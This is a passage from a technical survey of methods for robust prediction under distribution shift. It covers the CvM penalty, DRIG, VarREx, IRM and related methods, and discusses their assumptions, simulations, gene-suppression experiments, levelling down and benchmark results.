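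### When the method recovers the causal predictor

Constant error does not single out the causal predictor, because other predictors may have it too. Yang and colleagues therefore add an orthogonality condition, which requires every predictor with constant error to be uncorrelated with the noise ε in the answer. The risk of a predictor g is

E[ε²] + E[(g₀(x) − g(x))²] − 2 · E[ε · g(x)]

If the orthogonality condition holds, the last term is zero for every predictor with constant error, so g₀ has the lowest risk among these predictors. Under some regularity conditions, the solution then approaches g₀ as λ goes to infinity. A single dataset cannot show whether the orthogonality condition holds.

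The method can fail when there is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that affects both the inputs and the answer. A predictor that uses the affected inputs can have constant error and still be correlated with the noise. This gives it a lower risk than g₀, so the method ranks it above g₀. If the confounder affects the causes of the answer, the noise will usually depend on g₀(x), and even the causal predictor may not have constant error. The robustness theorem still holds in both cases because it relies only on reweighting.

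The method also changes nothing when the inputs and the answer are jointly Gaussian and the model can represent the least-squares solution. The least-squares error is then independent of the inputs, so its distribution is the same at every predicted level and the penalty is zero. Least squares also has the lowest risk, so it minimises the penalised objective at every λ, even if it relies on inputs that are effects of the answer.

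The assumption of constant noise also does not hold for verification, where the label is either "same person" or "different person". With these labels coded as 1 and 0, a perfectly calibrated prediction p has a mean squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.09 at p = 0.9. Because this error varies with the prediction, the penalty would count against even a correct classifier. The method would need a different measure of error for such labels.

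The penalty can also be used to test whether a predictor is g₀. For a predictor chosen without looking at the test sample, Yang and colleagues multiply the estimated penalty by the number of examples and divide by the variance of the squared errors. If the result is above 0.461, they reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the predictor is g₀. A lower value does not establish that the predictor is causal, since least squares has zero penalty in the Gaussian case.

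### Using observed environments as well: DRIG

Some datasets do come with environments, such as cells in which researchers have suppressed different genes. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, developed distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG) for such data. One environment serves as a reference with the weakest interventions. With r₀ for its risk, r_e for the risk in environment e, and ω_e for weights that sum to 1, DRIG minimises

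r₀ + γ · Σ_e ω_e · (r_e − r₀)

At γ = 1 this is the risk on the pooled data. Larger values extrapolate, as MM-REx does. For example, with equal weights on a reference risk of 0.2 and another risk of 0.4, γ = 5 gives 0.7, which is equivalent to weighting them by −1.5 and 2.5.

For linear models, Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG minimises the worst risk over shifts in directions resembling those in the training environments, up to a strength set by γ. Unlike the CvM guarantee, this one covers changes in the answer given the input. It is limited to directions that appear in the training data, and *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) shows that DRIG is no longer optimal when test shifts are strong in unseen directions. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026), Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues object to the need for a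 reference environment and a linear data-generating process. Their alternative requires neither and fits a linear predictor from any two environments.

Yang and colleagues combine CvM with DRIG by computing the CvM penalty in each observed environment, averaging the results and adding λ times this average to the DRIG objective. For linear predictors and γ ≥ 1, the combined objective is an upper bound on both the DRIG worst case and the penalised risk from the CvM theorem.

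Observed environments can also replace the orthogonality condition if every non-causal predictor has uneven error in at least one of them. In the linear Gaussian case, each environment adds one equation for the coefficients, so identifying the causal predictor generally requires at least as many sufficiently different environments as there are coefficients.

### How the penalty differs from VarREx

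VarREx penalises the variance of risk between environments, and the CvM penalty is close to a VarREx penalty on the threshold environments. The main difference is that CvM multiplies each gap in risk by the environment's share of the data. In the three-level example, the smallest environment accounts for 80% of the total squared gap without this factor and 50% with it. Small environments have the noisiest risk estimates, so the factor reduces the sampling noise that dominates VarREx on small samples.

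VarREx penalises the causal predictor when the noise in the answer differs between environments, but the environment-wise CvM penalty is zero for this predictor as long as its level of error is constant within each environment. Noise that grows with the predicted value is a problem for both penalties because it gives the causal predictor a positive CvM penalty and violates the assumption of equal predictability behind the causal theorems in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*.

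VarREx has the advantage when the relation between input and answer differs between observed environments, as it does for colour in Colored MNIST. A single dataset does not show such a change. Yang and colleagues did not test VarREx, so no measured comparison exists.

### Simulations

In the first simulation, the answer is y = 2x₁ + noise. A second input, x₂, is caused by the answer and equals 0.5y + noise. Both noise distributions have two separate peaks, which avoids the Gaussian case. The tests change only how x₂ depends on y. The table gives the mean squared error over 20 runs with 2,000 training examples each. The last column follows from the variance of y and is not in the paper.

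| Test data | ERM | CvM, λ = 10⁶ | Always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.86 | 4.01 | 8.01 |
| Effect has the opposite sign | 9.17 | 4.03 | 8.01 |
| Effect doubled, its noise tripled | 8.93 | 4.02 | 8.01 |
| Effect doubled, with the opposite sign | 13.86 | 4.01 | 8.01 |

The penalty almost exactly recovers the causal predictor 2x₁, whose error is about 4.01 in every test. The robustness theorem does not explain this result, because changing how x₂ depends on y changes the distribution of y given the input. The gain comes from identifying x₁ as the cause, and whether the penalty can do this depends on the shape of the noise distribution. With Gaussian noise of the same variances, ERM would have the same coefficients as it does here, about 1.39 on x₁ and 0.61 on x₂, and the penalty would leave them unchanged.

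The second simulation uses a small neural network, a non-linear causal function and inputs that mix the cause with the effect. Yang and colleagues averaged the errors over 50 runs. The last column is again calculated from the variance of y.

| Test data | ERM | λ = 100 | λ = 500 | λ = 5,000 | λ = 10,000 | Causal predictor | Always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.46 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
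| Effect has the opposite sign | 3.06 | 2.39 | 1.95 | 1.84 | 2.05 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Noise in the effect tripled | 2.41 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.58 | 1.87 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Effect doubled, with the opposite sign | 5.01 | 4.08 | 3.01 | 2.30 | 2.64 | 1.00 | 1.35 |

The penalty more than halves ERM's worst error, from 5.01 to 2.30, but the networks do not recover the causal predictor. In both tests with the opposite sign, every penalised network does worse than a constant prediction. The networks with λ = 100 and 500 are closest to the causal function, whereas the worst error is lowest at λ = 5,000. Yang and colleagues suggest that at large λ the network exploits chance variation in the estimated penalty and loses accuracy as a result. They have no rule for choosing λ from the training data.

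A third simulation creates three observed environments by adding a weak outside influence on x₂ to the linear design. Anchor regression, an earlier method that penalises the part of the error predictable from such an influence, had a worst error of 6.56. DRIG had 12.68, CvM without environment labels had 4.22, and the environment-wise penalty had 4.11, both alone and combined with DRIG. Each method used the setting that did best on the shifted test data.

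DRIG's result is surprisingly poor, since Shen and colleagues prove that its objective equals anchor regression's when environments differ only in their averages, as they do here. The gap between 6.56 and 12.68 must therefore come from limited data or the implementation. A likely cause is that DRIG multiplies small, noisy differences in risk by a large γ.

### Gene suppression in RPE1 cells

The real-data test uses measurements from *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* (Replogle, Saunders and colleagues, 2022). Researchers suppressed individual genes in RPE1 cells, a human cell line, and recorded the activity of many genes in each cell. The task, which follows the design of Shen and colleagues, is to predict the activity of one gene, EIF1, from that of nine others with a linear model. The training data contain 11,485 untreated control cells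 and 1,865 cells from ten environments, each with one of these ten genes suppressed. The 50 test environments have other genes suppressed and are the ones where least squares, trained on the control cells, did worst.

Yang and colleagues varied the number of suppression environments in training while keeping the total at about 5,000 cells. The table gives the mean squared error in the worst test environment, averaged over 20 random draws.

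| Suppression environments in training | Least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | CvM (environment-wise from 1 up) | DRIG with CvM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 7 | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.662 | 0.729 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

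With control cells alone, the CvM penalty reduces the worst error by a third. Adding more environments improves it almost no further, and DRIG outperforms it once training includes five environments. The combination is best in every row where it is available, but with seven or ten environments its lead over DRIG is only about the size of the standard errors.

Yang and colleagues chose the settings on the test environments, so these figures show what each method can achieve with ideal settings. In a separate comparison on all 13,350 training cells, the combination had a worst error of 0.681 and a median of 0.317, the lowest of the six methods. It also had the most chances to do well, with nine pairs of penalty weights and 25 possible stopping points, compared with six settings for DRIG.

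The CvM error hardly changes with the environments or the draw of cells. Either a causal predictor or a nearly constant one would produce this pattern. With control cells alone, the best λ was 10⁵ or 10⁶ in every draw, high enough for the penalty to outweigh accuracy. The error of always predicting the control average would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report it.

The assumptions are also doubtful for these data. *Comparison of transformations for single-cell RNA-seq data* explains that raw counts vary more for highly active genes, although preprocessing can reduce this. If EIF1 is noisier where its predicted activity is high, even the causal predictor has a positive penalty. One training environment suppresses EIF1 directly, which may change the mechanism that the method treats as fixed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the experiment as a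 stress test.

Treated and control cells also differ in cell cycle phase, which the model does not receive. *Systema*, a framework for evaluating predictions of gene suppression effects, reports that 46% of treated RPE1 cells were in the G1 phase, compared with 25% of control cells. If this phase affects both EIF1 and the nine other genes, it is a hidden confounder whose frequency changes between training and test. Even one suppression environment could then give DRIG some information about a shift common to many test environments, whereas reweighting control cells by predicted EIF1 activity would only partly reproduce that shift.

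## When balancing across constructed environments helps and when it fails

A balancing penalty responds to differences in performance between environments. It makes a model more robust if those differences have the same cause as the later drop in performance, and if the model has something better to rely on.

### The environments must vary in the right attribute

If every environment has the same attribute mixture, a feature that favours the majority works equally well in all of them, so the penalty does not discourage it. Large random samples come close to this. When 10% of the training classes belong to the minority type, the minority's share in random sets of 100 classes has a standard deviation of three percentage points. In the two-type Gaussian model, a shift of that size changes the expected AUC of the majority's coordinate by only about 0.004, whereas the expected AUC would differ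 by 0.12 between environments with 90% and 10% of the majority type. (The calculations with this model, here and below, are original.) Smaller samples vary more, but no sample can contain a type of class that the training set lacks.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, studied what happens when developers choose the wrong groups. In their four datasets, an attribute A agreed with the label Y in 87.5% of the training examples but was unrelated to it in the test data. In the chest X-ray dataset, Y was the presence of fluid around the lungs and A was the presence of a pacemaker. A second attribute, S, was the patient's sex. Sex did not cause the problem, but A agreed with Y in 95% of the examples for one sex and 80% for the other. This produced a gap in accuracy between the sexes, which might tempt a developer to rebalance the data by sex.

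The table gives the accuracy for the worse-off S group, averaged over group DRO and resampling. The last column is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the test distribution that either method can reach by reweighting the groups.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy, worse-off S group | Smallest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 0.527 |
| S | 69.4% | 0.527 |
| Random | 69.3% | 0.527 |
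| A and Y combined | 77.9% | 0.113 |
| A, Y and S combined | 79.2% | 0.000 |

Grouping by S does not help even the S groups, because the misleading link between A and Y remains inside each of them. The small losses relative to ERM in the table are within the variation between runs, but across all methods and datasets, grouping by S reduced performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Alloula and colleagues conclude that developers who don't know the cause of a disparity may do better without any mitigation. This advice applies less directly to Slavutsky and Benjamini's method, because the random groups in these experiments were large and had nearly identical compositions, whereas two-class samples differ a great deal.

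A split can also expose one unstable feature and miss another. Suppose that both labels are equally common and that two unstable features agree with the label in 90% and 80% of the examples, independently of each other given the label. EIIL would separate the examples according to whether the stronger feature agrees with the label. The weaker feature then agrees with the label in 80% of the examples in both environments, so it looks stable. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, prove that the best classifier under the invariance condition still uses the weaker feature in such cases. Random samples of classes avoid this problem because they vary in many attributes at once, although only slightly in each.

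Chen and colleagues add a second requirement, that labels occur in the same proportions in every environment. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, EIIL produced one environment with 2.87 examples of the first label for each example of the second, and another with 0.17. If a perfectly stable feature tripled the odds of the first label, that label's probability when the feature is present would be 90% in the first environment and 34% in the second, so the feature would fail the IRM condition. Slavutsky and Benjamini's environments meet the requirement because they have equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, although VarAUC does not strictly need it, since the AUC doesn't depend on how common the labels are.

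### A stable feature must exist and be good enough

A feature that works equally poorly for everyone also has low variance across environments. In the Gaussian model, the shared coordinate has an AUC of 0.608 when its class variance is 1. At a class variance of 0.24, its AUC is only 0.534, the same as that of the majority's coordinate after a reversal from 90% to 10%. When the class variance is below 0.24, switching to the shared coordinate makes the model worse both before and after the shift. Slavutsky and Benjamini's theory excludes this case by assuming that the shared class variance is at least as large as the variance within a class.

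How well the stable feature predicts the label also limits what any method can achieve, even one given the true environments. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues simulated data in which a stable feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. An unstable feature agreed with it 99.9% of the time in the first half of the training period, 70% in the second half, and as little as 10% in the tests. IRM with the true environments reached 85.5% accuracy in the worst test. When the stable feature agreed with the label only 80% of the time, IRM's worst-test accuracy fell to 75.7%.

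### The shift must be large enough to repay the cost

Giving up the majority's features lowers performance as long as the majority remains common. In the Gaussian model, the majority's coordinate still scores 0.616 if the majority's share falls from 90% to 60%, slightly more than the shared coordinate's 0.608. Switching to the shared coordinate loses 0.047 without a shift and gains 0.074 after a complete reversal, so it improves the average score only if the probability of a reversal is above about 39%.

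An experiment with real images shows a similar trade-off. Lin and colleagues trained networks to recognise smiles in CelebA photographs, using a training set in which gender was a misleading clue. Their method, ZIN, reduced training accuracy from 91.0% with ERM to 83.1%, but raised accuracy in the worst test environment from 47.6% to 67.3%. A developer who expected the link between gender and smiling to persist would have had little reason to accept the lower training accuracy.

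In Slavutsky and Benjamini's experiments, VarAUC barely reduced performance on the training mixture, so even a modest chance of a severe shift could justify using it. However, it did not improve performance with a 30% minority, and it requires extra tuning.

### Equal performance must be attainable

Suppose half of the environments contain sharp photographs, on which a network can reach an AUC of 0.95, and the other half contain blurred ones, on which it can reach at most 0.80. Training minimises the sum of two terms, the average of 1 − AUC across environments and λ times the standard deviation of the AUC.

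| Solution | AUC, sharp | AUC, blurred | Objective, λ = 0.5 | Objective, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable in each | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.163 | 0.238 |
| Equal | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

When λ is greater than 1, the second solution scores better on the training objective, even though it makes recognition worse on sharp photographs and no better on blurred ones. If nine environments in ten contain sharp photographs, this happens only when λ is above 3, because lowering their AUC then reduces the average AUC more. These thresholds do not transfer directly to the published penalty weights, because VarAUC adds its penalty to the contrastive loss. Worst-case training does not have this problem, since lowering the AUC on sharp photographs does not reduce the largest risk.

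Philosophers and lawyers call such an outcome levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply the term to fairness methods that close a gap by making better-off groups worse off, or by making every group worse off. They attribute it to measuring fairness only by the difference between groups, and propose setting a minimum acceptable performance for each group instead. A similar penalty for synthetic environments might be

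Σ_e max(0, τ − AUC_e)²

where τ is the minimum. With τ = 0.85, lowering the AUC on sharp photographs from 0.95 to 0.85 would not change the penalty at all, and lowering it further would increase it. Slavutsky and Benjamini did not test a penalty of this kind. It would have its own difficulty with small samples, because some environments would fall below the minimum by chance.

Levelling down also occurs in practice. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared a range of fairness methods on CelebA, with men and women as the groups and results averaged over 13 labels. Every existing method tested lowered accuracy for the worse-off group compared with its own unmodified baseline. Most also lowered the true positive rate, even though a standard fairness measure based on that rate improved.

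Their explanation is that large networks fit the training images almost perfectly. The groups then have nearly equal training accuracy whatever the penalty, and the gap between them on new images comes from poor generalisation. A penalty on the training data gives little information about that gap, although anything that makes the network worse overall may still reduce it. In verification, VarAUC would likewise have no differences in performance to penalise if a large network separated all its training classes.

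Zietlow and colleagues had more success generating new training images for whichever group did worst on held-out data. With four groups based on gender and the target label, accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Unlike levelling down, this trade-off helps the worst-off group, but the method requires group labels.

Meta's deployed Variance Reduction System is another example, although it concerns the distribution of advertisements rather than accuracy. Meta introduced it under a legal settlement to deliver certain advertisements more evenly across demographic groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the system reduced variance by the settlement's measures, but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement's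 measures did not require the total number of views to stay the same.

A developer can detect levelling down by comparing the model's performance in each environment with that of an ERM network. If the penalty lowers the AUC in the easy environments and raises it in the hard ones, the model may be relying less on an unstable feature. If the AUC in the hard environments does not improve, the developer should reduce λ.

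### What one dataset cannot reveal

Even a perfect algorithm with unlimited data cannot always identify which features are stable. Lin and colleagues show this with two versions of Colored MNIST. Each version has two environments of equal size, but the learner receives the data already mixed.

| | Digit agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, first environment | 75% | 80% |
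| Version 1, second environment | 75% | 90% |
| Version 1, mixed | 75% | 85% |
| Version 2, first environment | 80% | 85% |
| Version 2, second environment | 70% | 85% |
| Version 2, mixed | 75% | 85% |

Digit and colour are independent given the label in every environment, and they remain so after mixing because only one of them varies across environments in each version. Both features are right in 63.75% of the examples in either version, and each other combination also has the same frequency in both versions, so the two mixed datasets have the same distribution. An algorithm that is given only the mixture must therefore make the same choice in both versions, even though the stable feature is the digit in version 1 and the colour in version 2.

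The experiments confirm this. In the test environment, the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy, version 1 | Test accuracy, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, without environment labels | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL succeeds on version 1 because its reference model relies on the unstable feature, and it fails on version 2 because the model relies on the stable one. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that for any mixed dataset with stable and unstable features, some other process generates the same distribution but has a different set of stable features. Methods that work without environment labels must therefore rely on an assumption, even if it is unstated. The CvM penalty, for instance, assumes constant noise, and it has nothing to detect when the data are jointly Gaussian.

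Lin and colleagues replace the missing environment labels with additional information about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method uses this information to learn a split that makes the IRM condition as hard as possible to satisfy. In their setting, the method works if and only if two conditions hold. The stable features must predict the label equally well in every split that the information allows, and each unstable feature must change its relation to the label in at least one such split.

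EIIL violates the first condition because it can use labels to assign examples to environments. If it put all the examples that the stable feature misclassifies into one environment, for example, that feature would look unstable. In the CelebA experiment, the second condition mattered more. With one recorded attribute as additional information, Lin and colleagues' method reached 47.6% in the worst test environment, no better than ERM. It reached 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven.

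Slavutsky and Benjamini's method uses one dataset with no additional information of this kind, but it has class labels and assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class, P(z | c), stays fixed. The following example shows how much the method depends on that assumption.

Suppose that all the training photographs of each person come from the same week, so a person's hairstyle hardly changes between them. There are two possible worlds:

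- In the first, people keep their hairstyles for years. Hairstyle remains a good way to recognise them.
- In the second, people change their hairstyles often. The photographs at a building's entrance show different hairstyles from the ones in its database.

The training data are identical in both worlds. The hairstyle coordinate has a class variance of 10 and the face-shape coordinate has a class variance of 2, each with a variance of 1 within classes. If hairstyle works equally well for all types of people, its expected AUC is 0.81 in every attribute mixture, compared with 0.67 for face shape. Sampling different people reveals no instability, because each person's hairstyle is constant in the training data. Both the loss and the VarAUC penalty therefore favour hairstyle. Hairstyle is the right choice in the first world, but in the second it becomes unrelated to identity and its AUC falls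 to 0.5.

The assumption that P(z | c) stays fixed excludes the second world. The only remaining shift is a change in which people appear in the data, and sampling different people can simulate that. Class-level sampling therefore does not disprove the impossibility result, because it relies on an assumption that the developer has to justify from knowledge of how the data were collected. With photographs of each person from several years, the developer could test the assumption directly.

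### Correlated attributes and mixed shifts

Attributes rarely change alone. For example, if hair colour is correlated with sex, a larger share of blond people also means a different share of women. This still fits the formal problem if A stands for the combination of hair colour and sex, which has four values instead of two. Random samples of classes vary in all four proportions, so the developer does not need to know about the correlation.

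The difficulty is that some combinations are very rare. The CelebA experiment uses 150 two-person environments in each training step. With that number, if blond men make up 1% of a training set, an environment with two blond men appears only about once every 67 steps.

Larger environments contain rare types of people more often, but these people barely change the environment's average performance. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.95 on most negative pairs and 0.55 on pairs of two blond men. If such pairs make up 1% of the negative pairs in one environment and none in another, the two AUCs differ by only 0.004. An environment with just two people avoids this problem because all its negative pairs join those two people. This is an advantage of Slavutsky and Benjamini's very small environments, although each estimated AUC has sampling noise.

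Wang and colleagues' Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting (ECTR) addresses the problem of averages more directly by emphasising difficult examples in both the loss and the penalty. Their simulations reverse the link between an unstable feature and the label and also make the features much noisier. Under the most severe shift, ECTR gained about eight percentage points over a penalty with ordinary averages. It gained 5.5 and 3.2 points under the two milder shifts.

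This supports the idea that averages hide difficult cases, but the version with ordinary averages may have done worse partly because of its extreme weights. In the most severe setting, its weights were so concentrated that its effective sample size was 8% of the examples, compared with 70% for ECTR.

On real images, Wang and colleagues compared ECTR with VarREx on a CelebA task with known environments. ECTR reached 73.9% accuracy in the worst environment and VarREx 60.1%. ECTR's results were much less reliable on the most severe simulated shift. The first series of runs gave 68% accuracy for the worst group. In a second series of five runs, accuracy in the worst environment averaged 42%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. The two measures are not identical, but an average below 50% on a task with two labels means the model still often relied on the reversed feature.

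Emphasising difficult examples is also risky because mislabelled examples are difficult too. When Wang and colleagues corrupted 10% of the CelebA training labels, simply selecting the examples with the highest loss gave the corrupted ones about twice their proportional weight, while ECTR gave them almost exactly their proportional weight. In verification, the same problem would arise if a dataset listed one person under two names. Some pairs of that person's photographs would be labelled as negatives despite looking alike, and a method that emphasised them would train the network to separate photographs of the same person.

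### What broad benchmarks add

Researchers have compared balancing penalties most widely in domain generalisation, where a model is trained on several kinds of images and tested on a new kind. Early papers often claimed large gains over ERM, but in 2020 carefully tuned ERM matched the specialised methods on the DomainBed benchmark. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed compared 14 algorithms on seven image datasets and showed that most of the earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation.

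Recent results for IRM are similar. On VLCS, a collection of four photograph datasets, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists average accuracies of 77.5% for ERM, 78.5% for IRM and 76.7% for group DRO. These differences are about as large as the uncertainty in the results for individual domains.

On the four image styles of PACS, some newer methods do better. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives these averages:

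| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 83.8% |
| IRM | A penalty if one classifier is not optimal everywhere | 81.1% |
| CORAL | A penalty on differences in feature statistics | 83.5% |
| Fishr | A penalty on differences in gradient variance | 85.5% |
| SAGM | A search for solutions that tolerate small parameter changes | 86.4% |

Fishr's lead over ERM suggests that balancing a suitable quantity across environments can help. But SAGM, which does not depend on comparing environments, has a higher average than Fishr, so a developer should compare a balancing penalty with both plain ERM and other ways to improve generalisation. Most of IRM's shortfall against ERM comes from sketches, where IRM scored 71.1% and ERM scored 77.1%.

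These results are a reason for caution about new penalties, but the benchmarks do not test the conditions for which Slavutsky and Benjamini designed their method. The benchmarks use predefined environments and the same classes in training and testing. Moving from photographs to sketches also changes the distribution of inputs within each class, which their method assumes is fixed.

Pretraining further reduces the room for improvement. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compares training methods on a ResNet18, an image network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. With the pretrained layers frozen, the paper's new method had the highest accuracy on three benchmarks, with average gains of about two to four percentage points. When training updated the whole network, the advantage disappeared on PACS photographs, where ERM scored 95.1%, IRM 95.2% and the new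 method 95.0%. Photographs are the easiest test for a network pretrained on photographs, so this comparison does not show what would happen on sketches. Testing VarAUC on a large pretrained face recognition network would show whether it still helps when the starting representation is good.
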